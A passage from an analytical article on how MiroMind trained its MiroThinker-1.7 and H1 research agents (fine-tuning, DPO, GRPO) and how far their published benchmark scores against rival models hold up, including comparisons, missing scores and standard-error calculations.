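The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce complete trajectories by stronger agents. MiroMind found that even trajectories from strong models contained repeated text, broken tool calls, calls to tools that don't exist and failures to retry after an error. It removed or repaired these using fixed rules. The loss adds up the model's errors over every step:

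Fine-tuning loss = −E[Σₜ log π(Tₜ, Aₜ | x, Hₜ)]

T, A and H stand for thought, action and record, as in the agent loop, and x is the question. The formula leaves out predictions of the observations, so the model learns to write a good search query but not to predict the page it returns. No tools run during this stage, and the software shows the model the results that the expert received.

During imitation training, the model always continues from the expert's history, so it gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes this weakness as a tendency towards "mimicry without exploration". The next two stages address it by using the model's own attempts.

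### Preferring attempts that reach the right answer

In the third stage, MiroMind collects pairs of trajectories for the same question. One, H⁺, ends in the right answer and the other, H⁻, in a wrong one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the model favour H⁺ more strongly than it did before:

DPO loss = −log σ(β[D − D₀])

D = log π(H⁺ | x) − log π(H⁻ | x)

D measures how much more probable the correct trajectory is than the wrong one under the current model. D₀ is the same quantity for a frozen copy of the model from the end of the second stage. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much differences from the frozen copy count.

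At the start D equals D₀, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises D by 10, σ rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The model could achieve this by making both trajectories less probable, as long as the wrong one's probability falls further. MiroMind therefore adds the fine-tuning loss for the correct trajectory, multiplied by a weight λ, to keep that trajectory probable.

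MiroMind says it ranks trajectories only by whether the final answer is correct. Other developers also reward a certain length of plan or number of steps, which MiroMind found to bias the model and make it less adaptable. But MiroMind's quality filter accepts a correct trajectory only if it contains coherent reasoning and an explicit plan, whereas a wrong one needs only a valid final answer and clean formatting. The model may therefore learn to favour visible planning as well as correct answers.

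For MiroThinker-1.7-mini, MiroMind added what it calls preference distillation. A stronger model supplies guidance on which trajectories to prefer, in addition to the labels of right and wrong. MiroMind reports that this worked better than ordinary DPO, but gives no formula or figures and doesn't name the stronger model.

### Reinforcement learning on the live web

In the last stage the agent searches the live web itself, and a model judge compares its final answer with the reference answer. The reward for a trajectory H is

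R(x, H) = α₁R_correct(H) − α₂R_format(H)

The first term rewards a correct answer and the second penalizes failure to follow the required format. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance between them.

MiroMind uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent makes G attempts at the same question, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The difference is the attempt's advantage:

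Âᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_G) / G

Suppose G is 8, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every attempt follows the format. The advantages then depend on how many of the eight attempts succeed.

| Correct attempts | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
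| 8 of 8 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces rare successes and strongly discourages rare failures. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, the agent learns nothing from the reward, so MiroMind needs questions near the limit of the agent's ability.

A training method that only raised and lowered the probabilities of the agent's moves could make the agent too predictable, a problem researchers call entropy collapse. When an attempt has a negative advantage, training lowers the probability of every move in it, including sensible ones. For example, the agent might try an unusual but useful query, then misread a page 50 turns later and give the wrong answer. Training would then make the query less likely. After enough failures like this, the agent may stop trying such queries, and it can't learn from moves it never makes.

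MiroMind's full objective contains a penalty against it:

Objective = E[Â log π(H | x) − Σₜ βₜ KL(π ‖ π₀)]

Training makes this quantity as large as possible, although MiroMind labels it a loss. The first part makes good attempts more probable and bad ones less so. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved from those of a reference model, π₀. In this formula t counts tokens rather than turns, and the weight βₜ can change from one token to the next:

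βₜ = β₀ + β₁ if Â < 0 and log π(aₜ | sₜ) < τ

βₜ = β₀ otherwise

Here aₜ is the token the agent wrote, and sₜ is the context at that point. The basic penalty β₀ applies to every token. The extra penalty β₁ applies only if the attempt did worse than the group's average and the token was already improbable (log probability below the threshold τ). This extra penalty keeps the model closer to the reference model where training could otherwise push a rare token's probability close to zero. Version 1.0 used the same penalty for every token.

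One attempt may finish in a few turns while another takes hundreds. If the software fills each training batch with the first attempts to finish, quick ones will dominate. MiroMind now gives slow attempts priority so that hard questions enter training sooner. It uses each batch for one update to the model, and then the agent makes new attempts.

The reward doesn't fully match MiroMind's argument for improving each step. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer found through careful research, and an agent that misreads its last page after 100 good turns gets no reward for those turns. DPO has the same limitation, so mid-training is the only stage that selects good behaviour turn by turn.

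MiroMind tracked the mini model's progress in this stage on 200 hard questions from BrowseComp. Tracking a score doesn't train the model on the questions, but if MiroMind also used the results to decide when to stop training or which version to release, the model's BrowseComp score would be slightly too high.

### What MiroMind leaves out

The technical report doesn't say how many questions or trajectories MiroMind used, what the training cost or how much computing it took. It gives no values for G, the reward weights, β, λ or τ, and doesn't name the models that wrote the questions, judged the plans or produced the expert trajectories. For version 1.0, MiroMind named OpenAI's GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3.1 among the models used to produce its trajectories.

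The identity of these teachers matters because a model can learn much of its skill from them. If 1.7's teachers were much stronger than 1.0's, they could account for part of the improvement that MiroMind attributes to its new training stage.

MiroMind used to share more. In August 2025 it released MiroVerse, a set of 147,000 open training samples, and promised monthly updates. It said the data for both fine-tuning and DPO made the results of MiroThinker 0.1 easy to reproduce. By spring 2026 the collection had about 228,000 entries on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but MiroMind had last updated it in January, two months before releasing 1.7. Open weights alone don't let outsiders test how much each part of the recipe contributed.

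### How the recipe compares with other open agents

Mid-training was new to MiroThinker, but Su, Zhang and colleagues had already proposed it for research agents in September 2025, in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training*. They argued that without it, a general model has to learn to act as an agent and to match expert trajectories at the same time, and that these two aims conflict. Tongyi DeepResearch, from the same laboratory at Alibaba, and REDSearcher both adopted the idea, starting with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and moving on to 128,000.

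The newest comparison is DR Tulu 2, a 4-billion-parameter research agent that the Allen Institute for AI released on 1 December 2026. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes training it by reinforcement learning alone, without expert trajectories. Its predecessor, described in *DR Tulu* (2025), was fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Mid-training | Expert trajectories | DPO | Search during reinforcement learning |
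|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-1.7 | yes | yes | yes | live web |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | yes | yes | no | live web, after trials in simulation |
| REDSearcher | yes | yes | no | live web, after trials in simulation |
| DR Tulu 2 | no | no | no | simulation |

REDSearcher differs most from MiroThinker in its questions. Its developers want facts that form loops, because a solver can work through a tree one branch at a time. In the Clifton example, they would welcome the fact that Brunel also designed the Hungerford bridge. It would tie the engineer and the two bridges together, so the solver would have to find a combination that fits all three links at once. They estimate the reasoning cost as roughly

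N · dᵏ⁺¹

where N is the number of steps, d is the number of candidates at each step and k, the treewidth, measures how tightly the facts depend on each other. With ten candidates, a tree (k = 1) costs about 100 units per step and a simple loop (k = 2) about 1,000. By this measure WebHop's trees are the easy case. But the formula ignores how vague the clues are, and MiroMind tests difficulty directly by having agents try the questions.

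The versions of GRPO differ slightly, in ways that affect what the agent learns. REDSearcher divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives even more weight to success on hard questions. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises from 0.875 to 2.65, while if four succeed, each one's advantage rises from 0.5 to 1. Neither REDSearcher nor Tongyi DeepResearch uses a format penalty, because fine-tuning has already taught the format.

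Tongyi's researchers also saw failed attempts destabilize training. They left some of them out, such as those that ran too long to give an answer, whereas MiroMind adds a penalty instead. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* concludes that good data and a stable training environment matter more than the choice of algorithm. If so, the algorithm MiroMind published matters less than the data and training environment it withheld.

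DR Tulu 2 suggests that agents may not need to search the live web during training. Chen and colleagues have a research agent explore a collection of documents and write questions. They then predict which searches the agent being trained would make, fetch the matching web pages once and store them locally. During training, the agent searches only these stored pages. Search fees came to $17.52, compared with $4,548 on the live web, and the time spent waiting for searches in each attempt fell from 186 seconds to 0.8.

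Training in simulation was cheaper and did not produce a worse agent. When Chen and colleagues tested on the live web, the model trained in simulation scored 38.2%, the one trained on the live web 35.4% and the untrained model 27.5%. The final agent scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, well below MiroThinker-1.7's 74.0%, but MiroThinker-1.7 has almost 60 times as many parameters.

Earlier results were less favourable to simulation. Tongyi's researchers reported a "notable" gap between simulated and real search. In *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), an agent trained on a local copy of Wikipedia scored 1.88 points lower than one trained on live search, although training was 13 times faster. Tongyi's simulation also relied on Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues found that adding web pages chosen for the questions worked better than a fixed collection like Wikipedia, so the earlier gaps may have come from the documents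 rather than from simulation itself.

Training on a simulated search engine can even produce better search habits than training on a real one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) deliberately left details out of its simulated search results. Its agent learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 to 4 per task, while an agent trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because the extracts often seemed to be enough. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many items, the agent trained in simulation scored 50.3% and the other scored 45.6%. When Chen and colleagues gave their learner a weaker search tool, it similarly searched more persistently and later did better on the live web.

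The potential savings are large for MiroMind, whose agent may make hundreds of tool calls in every attempt. No one has yet shown that the result holds for a model of 235 billion parameters or for searches as long as MiroThinker's, but Chen and colleagues released their training environments along with the model, so other researchers can test whether it does.

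## The published scores against rival models

MiroMind published scores for 11 tests, and H1 comes first on seven of them, but few of those results involve the three rivals named in the most common version of the claim. The table below gives the percentage scores from the technical report, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*. A dash means MiroMind lists no score for that model. The last column shows the best result among all other rivals in the report's tables.

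| Test | 1.7-mini | 1.7 | H1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best other rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 67.9 | 74.0 | 88.2 | 82.7 | 84.0 | 85.9 | Qwen3.5-397B, 78.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 72.3 | 75.3 | 84.4 | – | – | – | Seed-2.0-Pro, 82.4 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 67.9 | 71.5 | 79.0 | – | – | – | GPT-5.2, 77.1 |
| GAIA | 80.3 | 82.7 | 88.5 | – | – | – | GPT-5, 76.4 |
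| SEAL-0 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 61.3 | – | – | – | Kimi K2.5, 57.4 |
| FinSearchComp | 62.6 | 67.9 | 73.9 | – | – | – | GPT-5.2, 73.8 |
| MedBrowseComp | 48.2 | 54.2 | 56.5 | – | – | – | Qwen3.5-397B, 47.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 36.4 | 42.9 | 47.7 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 51.4 | Seed-2.0-Pro, 54.2 |
| DeepSearchQA | 67.9 | 72.1 | 80.6 | – | 91.3 | – | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 57.2 | 62.0 | 72.0 | – | – | – | GPT-5, 75.0 |
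| SUPERChem | 36.8 | 42.1 | 51.3 | – | – | – | Gemini 3 Pro, 63.2 |

SEAL-0 has questions for which web searches return noisy results. SUPERChem tests chemistry, while FinSearchComp and MedBrowseComp test research in finance and medicine. MiroMind ran its own models and took most of the rivals' scores from other organizations' reports. It lists WebWalkerQA and FRAMES, two more tests of search and reasoning, among its benchmarks but gives no scores for them.

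Across eleven tests, MiroMind has figures for only seven of the 33 possible comparisons between H1 and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. H1 wins three of the seven, all on BrowseComp, and loses the other four. The claim that it beat all three models therefore depends on a single test.

### BrowseComp and the missing scores

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so H1's published lead is about 29 questions over Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53 over Claude Opus 4.6 and 70 over GPT-5.4. These differences are not adjusted for chance or for answers that have leaked onto the web.

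But OpenAI had already published a higher score. On 5 March 2026, it announced GPT-5.4 and released GPT-5.4 Pro, a version for people who want the best possible performance on complex tasks. OpenAI reported that Pro scored 89.3% on BrowseComp and called it a new state of the art. MiroMind released its models six days later, and H1's score was 1.1 points lower, a difference of about 14 questions.

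MiroMind almost certainly saw this result. It cites OpenAI's announcement as its source for GPT-5.4, and in OpenAI's table the 89.3% for Pro is next to the 82.7% that MiroMind copied. Anthropic had also reported about 86.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a multi-agent setup, where several copies of the model share the work, but MiroMind's table includes only the 84.0% for Opus working alone.

H1's score depends on how much computing MiroMind allowed. The 88.2% comes from a run with 64 times the base amount. In a figure caption in *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind describes 16 times as "the default budget for all benchmarks", and H1 scored 85.9% with that budget. That equals Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and is slightly below the score of the multi-agent version of Opus 4.6 and 3.4 points below GPT-5.4 Pro's.

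The main results table lists the 88.2% BrowseComp score without a note about the larger budget. If 16 times was the default, that score used four times as much computing as the H1 scores beside it. The extra computing produced about 29 more correct answers, which is all of H1's lead over Gemini.

Developers usually publish their best result, so using a high budget is acceptable in itself. For example, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports each score as the maximum at any effort setting. MiroMind erred by comparing its best result with those of rivals' ordinary versions when results for their stronger versions were available.

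### What a fair comparison would require

H1 can choose among several attempts at a question, so its score measures something different from the score of a single model working alone. MiroMind says it obtained all its results with a "straightforward ReAct-style agent", which describes MiroThinker-1.7 but not H1, because H1 also uses verifiers.

MiroMind could reasonably argue that H1 should be judged as a product, because users care about the answer and not about how many attempts it took. The right rival is then GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI sells for the same kind of work, and H1 narrowly loses to it.

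MiroThinker-1.7 is the right entry for comparing the underlying models. Its 74.0% is about 9 points below GPT-5.4, 10 below Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 below Gemini 3.1 Pro. This comparison still isn't strictly one attempt each, because MiroThinker-1.7 can restart up to five times if it fails to produce an answer, and developers manage long searches in different ways.

The table below compares how much each developer gains on BrowseComp from using more computing or more agents. It pairs the ordinary version's score with the stronger version's. The figures for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5, two later Anthropic models, come from R&D World (2026), a trade publication that compiled them from Anthropic's documents. The last column gives the net share of the ordinary version's wrong answers that the stronger version eliminated.

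| Ordinary version | Score | Stronger version | Score | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0% | multi-agent | 86.6% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | multi-agent | 88.5% | 27% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | multi-agent | 93.3% | 44% |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0% | H1, 16 times base computing | 85.9% | 46% |
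| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0% | H1, 64 times base computing | 88.2% | 55% |

Even with the default budget, H1 removes a slightly larger share of errors than any of the other stronger versions. GPT-5.2 started from a lower score than MiroThinker-1.7, yet its Pro version removed only 35% of its errors. This counts against the idea that H1 may have done well because a weaker starting model leaves more errors that are easy to fix. The table is better evidence for MiroMind's checking method than the ranking the company advertised.

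The table can't show how much money or computing each improvement took. H1 might remove more errors because its verifiers are better or because MiroMind used more of either on each question. A fair test would give every system the same budget of money or computing and plot its accuracy as the budget grows. MiroMind publishes no per-question figures that would allow this.

OpenAI's prices give a rough idea of how much more computing Pro uses than GPT-5.4. Developers pay $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4, and 12 times as much for Pro, at $30 and $180. If both versions used the same number of tokens, Pro would cost 12 times as much to run for its 6.6 extra points. But their token use may differ, and price doesn't measure computing directly, so these figures can't settle whether 64 times MiroThinker's base computing is more or less than what Pro uses.

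The systems would also need the same search engine, the same list of blocked websites and the same test date. OpenAI warns that its scores for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differ partly because its search system and the internet changed between the two tests. OpenAI also blocked more websites for GPT-5.4. MiroThinker searches through Google, while OpenAI's models used the ChatGPT search tool.

Later results show how much such details can matter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 91.2% on BrowseComp when software condensed its history during long searches and 90.4% when it kept everything in a context window of a million tokens. Moonshot AI lists Claude Fable 5 at 88.0%, while OpenAI lists it at 87.4%. Differences of half a point to a point would not erase H1's 2.3-point lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro at the larger budget, but they are large enough to make the order of H1 and GPT-5.4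 Pro uncertain.

### BrowseComp-ZH

H1 leads by less on the Chinese test than on BrowseComp. It scored 84.4%, and Seed-2.0-Pro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 82.4%. The test has 289 questions, so a 2-point lead is about six questions.

MiroMind has no BrowseComp-ZH scores for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It lists their predecessors instead, with Gemini 3 Pro at 66.8%, GPT-5 at 65.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 62.4%. H1 beats all three by at least 17 points, but they were all far weaker than their successors on BrowseComp, the English test. Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.2% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 85.9%, while GPT-5 scored 54.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 82.7%.

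A rough projection suggests that the missing models could have changed the BrowseComp-ZH ranking. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the share of wrong answers on BrowseComp fell from 45.1% to 17.3%. A proportional fall on BrowseComp-ZH would raise OpenAI's score from 65.0% to about 87%. The same calculation gives about 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 81% for Claude Opus 4.6, which would put GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of H1.

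These scores are projections and may be inaccurate, because the developers may have improved their search tools more for English pages than for Chinese ones, and the older models' scores come from several different setups. But the projection shows why the old scores can't support the claim in the launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, that H1 beat every major model on both tests.

The open models have a stronger claim here. MiroThinker-1.7 scored 75.3%, ahead of GLM-5.0 at 72.7% and Qwen3.5-397B at 70.3%. The mini version nearly matched GLM-5.0, at 72.3%. MiroThinker has improved quickly on this test. The largest version 1.0 model scored 55.6% in November 2025, according to Neurohive's *MiroThinker v1.0*, an article on an AI news site.

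### FrontierScience

H1 scored 79.0% on the Olympiad part of FrontierScience, ahead of GPT-5.2 (77.1%), Gemini 3 Pro (76.1%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (71.4%). The test has 100 problems, so H1's lead over GPT-5.2 is about two problems. MiroMind again compares H1 with the previous generation of rival models, although its other results table includes GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

GPT-5.4 was probably better than GPT-5.2 on these problems too. OpenAI reported that scores on the harder Research part rose from 25.2% to 33.0% between the two versions. A quarter of that gain on the Olympiad part would have brought GPT-5.4 level with H1.

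The comparison may also be uneven because MiroThinker can search the web and run programs while it works on a problem, and MiroMind doesn't say whether the rivals could. Tools can raise a score by much more than H1's lead of 1.9 points. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 39.8% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 52.1% with them.

H1's improvement over MiroThinker-1.7 is easier to interpret because MiroMind tested both models itself. The score rose from 71.5% to 79.0%, so H1 made about a quarter fewer errors. MiroThinker-1.7 matched Claude Opus 4.5, a good result for a model trained mainly to search.

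In its launch post, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1*, MiroMind also claims a lead on FrontierScience-Research, but the text of the post includes no score for either FrontierScience-Research or FrontierScience-Olympiad. The technical report includes a score only for Olympiad and doesn't mention Research.

To lead on the Research part in March 2026, H1 would have had to beat the 36.7% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Pro, or about 22 of the 60 problems. Ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 33.0%, about 20 problems, and GPT-5.2 scored 25.2%, about 15. MiroMind gave no number for H1, so readers can't tell which of these models it surpassed, if any. One reason to give the claim little weight is that it doesn't appear in the technical report, which was published five days after the models.

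### Leads over few rivals

MiroMind describes H1's 88.5% on GAIA as a new state of the art, 12.1 points above the "previous leading model", GPT-5, at 76.4%. The supporting table has GAIA scores for only two rivals, GPT-5 and Tongyi DeepResearch, and omits MiroMind's own earlier model. According to Neurohive, the 72-billion-parameter MiroThinker 1.0 scored 81.9% on GAIA in November 2025, more than 5 points above GPT-5.

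H1 scores 6.6 points higher than that model, about half the advertised improvement. MiroThinker-1.7 is less than a point better than its predecessor, and 1.7-mini is slightly worse. The comparison isn't exact, since MiroMind may have used a different selection of GAIA questions for version 1.0. Still, MiroMind had already published a higher score than GPT-5's, so it should not have called GPT-5 the previous leader without explaining the difference.

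MiroMind also writes that 1.7-mini beats GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on both BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA. Its table has no GAIA score for DeepSeek-V3.2, so it supports only three of those four comparisons.

The launch post says that H1 "leads the field" on FinSearchComp, where it scored 73.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 73.8%. On MedBrowseComp, H1 scored 56.5%, nearly 9 points above Qwen3.5-397B, which MiroMind tested itself. That lead is substantial, but the table includes no other outside models, so it doesn't show how H1 compares with the rest of the field.

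SEAL-0 is a better case. H1 scored 61.3%, ahead of seven rivals with published scores, the nearest being Kimi K2.5 at 57.4%. MiroMind argues that checking is most useful when search results are noisy, and H1's 8.3-point gain over MiroThinker-1.7 fits that explanation. This comparison also lacks the three newest closed models.

### Where H1 trails

H1's weakest result against current rivals is on Humanity's Last Exam, where it scored 47.7%, below seven models in MiroMind's table. These include GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all above 51%, and the open models GLM-5.0, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-5.4 Pro, the closest counterpart to H1, scored 58.7%. The exact gaps are uncertain because MiroMind used only text questions, while some rivals' scores may cover the full exam.

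MiroThinker has gained on its rivals on BrowseComp but not on this exam. In the *MiroThinker v1.0 Technical Report*, MiroMind's best model scored 37.7% on the exam, 3.9 points behind ChatGPT Agent, and trailed it by 21.8 points on BrowseComp. By March 2026, H1 was ahead of every rival in MiroMind's table on BrowseComp but 6.5 points behind the best rival on the exam.

Extra checking helps less when an agent lacks the expert knowledge a question requires, because even a good verifier can't pick out the right idea if none of the agent's attempts contains it. H1 made only about 8% fewer errors than MiroThinker-1.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 46% fewer on BrowseComp with the default budget. Part of the reason is probably MiroThinker's base model, Qwen3. The newer Qwen3.5-397B scores more than 5 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7 on the exam without any of MiroMind's training.

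H1 was similarly weak on SUPERChem. It scored 51.3%, behind Gemini 3 Pro (63.2%), GPT-5.2 (58.0%) and Seed-2.0-Pro (53.0%) but 8 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro was already one version old when MiroMind published the comparison.

The DeepSearchQA result is more surprising because the benchmark tests search. H1 scored 80.6%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 80.0% and far behind Claude Opus 4.6 at 91.3%. When a question asks for a complete list, a verifier can check each item but can't easily detect a missing one. H1's method may therefore suit this task less well, though H1 still scored 8.5 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7.

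Part of the gap could come from the scoring. Some developers report F1 on this test, which combines the share of an agent's items that are right with the share of the correct list that it found. An agent that finds nine of ten correct items and lists no wrong ones gets an F1 score of about 95% for that question, but it gets zero if only a complete list counts. MiroMind doesn't name its measure. If it counted only complete lists and Anthropic used F1, the difference of nearly 11 points would exaggerate Claude's advantage.

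On xbench-DeepSearch, H1 scored 72.0%, 3 points below GPT-5. MiroMind describes this as narrowing the gap, and H1 did score 10 points higher than MiroThinker-1.7. But GPT-5 was several versions old by then, and MiroMind lists no scores for later versions.

### The best case for MiroMind

MiroMind says it created H1 by adding its checking method to MiroThinker-1.7, an open model with 235 billion parameters. If so, a model that anyone can download, with the right software around it, reached the range of the best closed systems of March 2026. This is the strongest argument for MiroMind's achievement, and it holds even if H1 doesn't rank first. Even at the default budget, H1 was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of the ordinary versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

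H1 is built on MiroThinker-1.7, which scored 74.0% on BrowseComp. The open models Qwen3.5-397B, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.0 scored slightly higher, between 75.9% and 78.6%. H1 scored about 10 points above the best of them. MiroMind has not published the verifiers, so other developers can't try them on those stronger models.

The case is weaker because MiroMind doesn't say which models do the checking, so H1 may depend on more than the open weights. Someone who downloads MiroThinker-1.7 gets the system that scored 74.0% and would have to build the part that adds 12 to 14 points.

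That qualification doesn't apply to the mini version, which scored 67.9% on BrowseComp with only about 3 billion parameters active for each token. Tongyi DeepResearch, which has the same total size, scored 43.4%. Mini matched Claude Opus 4.5 (67.8%) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (67.6%) and beat GPT-5.2 (65.8%). An organization that wants to run a search agent on its own machines may find a small open model that equals the previous generation of closed ones more useful than a larger model with a disputed first place.

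Mini scored lower on other benchmarks. It scored 36.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 7 points below Claude Opus 4.5, and 36.8% on SUPERChem, about 6 points below. These scores suggest that MiroMind made a small model very good at finding facts, but not as capable as a large one overall.

### BrowseComp scores in late 2026

H1's score is no longer near the top. The table below gives the highest BrowseComp results from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI in 2026, along with the March results for comparison and the date each score appeared.

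| System | Reported by | Weights | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1, 64 times base computing | March | closed | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March | closed | 89.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | closed | 88.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5, multi-agent | June | closed | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | closed | 90.4% |
| Kimi K3 | July | open | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | closed | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | closed | 91.5% |

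By June, a single Claude Mythos 5 agent had almost equalled H1's best score of 88.2%. R&D World lists it at 88.0% and the multi-agent version at 93.3%, the highest score in the table. The multi-agent version is the fairest comparison with H1, since both systems do more than run one agent once.

Kimi K3 is the most important comparison for MiroMind's best case, because it also has open weights. It scored 3 points higher than H1 without H1's verifiers, four months after H1's release. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* reports that this result cost $2.03 per question, about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the weights are available on Hugging Face. By the summer, it was therefore no longer unusual for an open model to be among the top scorers on this test.

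MiroThinker still has the advantage of being smaller. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 12 times as many as MiroThinker-1.7, and Moonshot AI recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialized AI chips). Few organizations own that many. The mini version of MiroThinker is smaller still, and none of these later results shows that a model of its size can do better.

The leading single-agent scores, from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, are also now within 1.1 points of each other, about the same as the gap between H1 and GPT-5.4 Pro in March. BrowseComp therefore does little to separate the best models. The record may have risen again since September, because Anthropic released another generation of models on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google's latest score in these comparisons is still the 85.9% for Gemini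 3.1 Pro.

H1 has fallen further behind on Humanity's Last Exam. In September, OpenAI listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% with tools, 17 points above H1, and its own GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%. Kimi K3, the best open model, scored 56.0%, about 8 points above H1.

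## How far the scores can be trusted

H1 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro, its closest named rival, by 2.3 points on BrowseComp, or about 29 questions. Luck, leaked answers or a different test setup could each produce a gap of that size. MiroMind took some precautions against all three. The best check would be an independent repeat of the tests, but searches of 2026 papers and leaderboards found no clear case of one.

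### Luck

BrowseComp's 1,266 questions are a sample of all the hard questions that OpenAI's writers could have asked. Another set of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and the standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that difference. For a score p on n questions,

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for H1's score is √(0.882 × 0.118 / 1,266), or 0.9 points, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro's it is 1.0. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the gap between them is √(0.9² + 1.0²), or 1.3 points, so H1's lead is about 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least that much, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Researchers usually look for a gap of at least two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about 5% of the time.

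The table repeats the calculation for H1's other close comparisons.

| Test | Questions | Rival | H1's lead (points) | SE of the lead | Lead in SEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | GPT-5.4 Pro | −1.1 | 1.3 | −0.9 |
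| BrowseComp-ZH | 289 | Seed-2.0-Pro | 2.0 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 100 | GPT-5.2 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 0.3 |

Luck probably doesn't explain H1's leads over GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at its larger computing budget. It could easily explain the gap between H1 and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the scores don't show which of those two is better. The leads on the other two tests are even weaker evidence. Two equal systems would differ by at least 2 points on BrowseComp-ZH about half the time, and a 2-point lead would reach two standard errors only if the test had nearly 2,800 questions. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, equal systems would show a gap at least as large as H1's about three times in four.

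MiroMind reports no error bars. To reduce the effect of luck, it averages several runs. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* reports three runs for BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH and eight for FrontierScience-Olympiad. The captions describe these as averages for "our MiroThinker-1.7 models", so H1, which costs far more to run, may not have had as many.

Repeated runs remove only part of the error. If an agent can solve a question half the time, a single attempt is a coin toss, and averaging several attempts helps. But averaging can't correct for a set of questions that happens to suit one agent. With k runs,

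SE² = (Q + R / k) / n

Q measures how much the agent's chance of success varies from question to question, and R measures how much its results vary by chance on the same question. Running each question more times reduces only the second term.

Suppose H1 always solves 82% of questions, never solves 5.6%, and solves each of the other 12.4% half the time. Its average score is then 88.2%, the variance between runs on the same question (R) averages 0.031, and the variance in solve rates across questions (Q) is 0.073. The standard error is 0.91 percentage points with one run, 0.81 with three, and 0.76 even with an unlimited number.

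Someone who wants to know only whether H1 does better on these 1,266 questions can ignore Q. In the example, three runs would then give H1's average a standard error of just 0.3 points. But MiroMind's claim to lead in research ability is about questions in general, so Q matters.

Comparing H1 and Gemini question by question would measure the gap between them more precisely. If their successes were unrelated, H1 alone would solve about 157 questions and Gemini alone about 128, and the 29-question gap would have a standard error of about 17 questions. Real systems tend to fail on the same hard questions, which makes the standard error smaller. For example, if both failed on 109 questions and their total scores stayed the same, H1 alone would solve 69 and Gemini alone 40. The standard error would then be about 10 questions, and H1's lead would rise from 1.7 standard errors to 2.8. MiroMind could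 therefore have a stronger case than its totals suggest, but showing this would require both systems' results on each question, and the technical report gives only totals.

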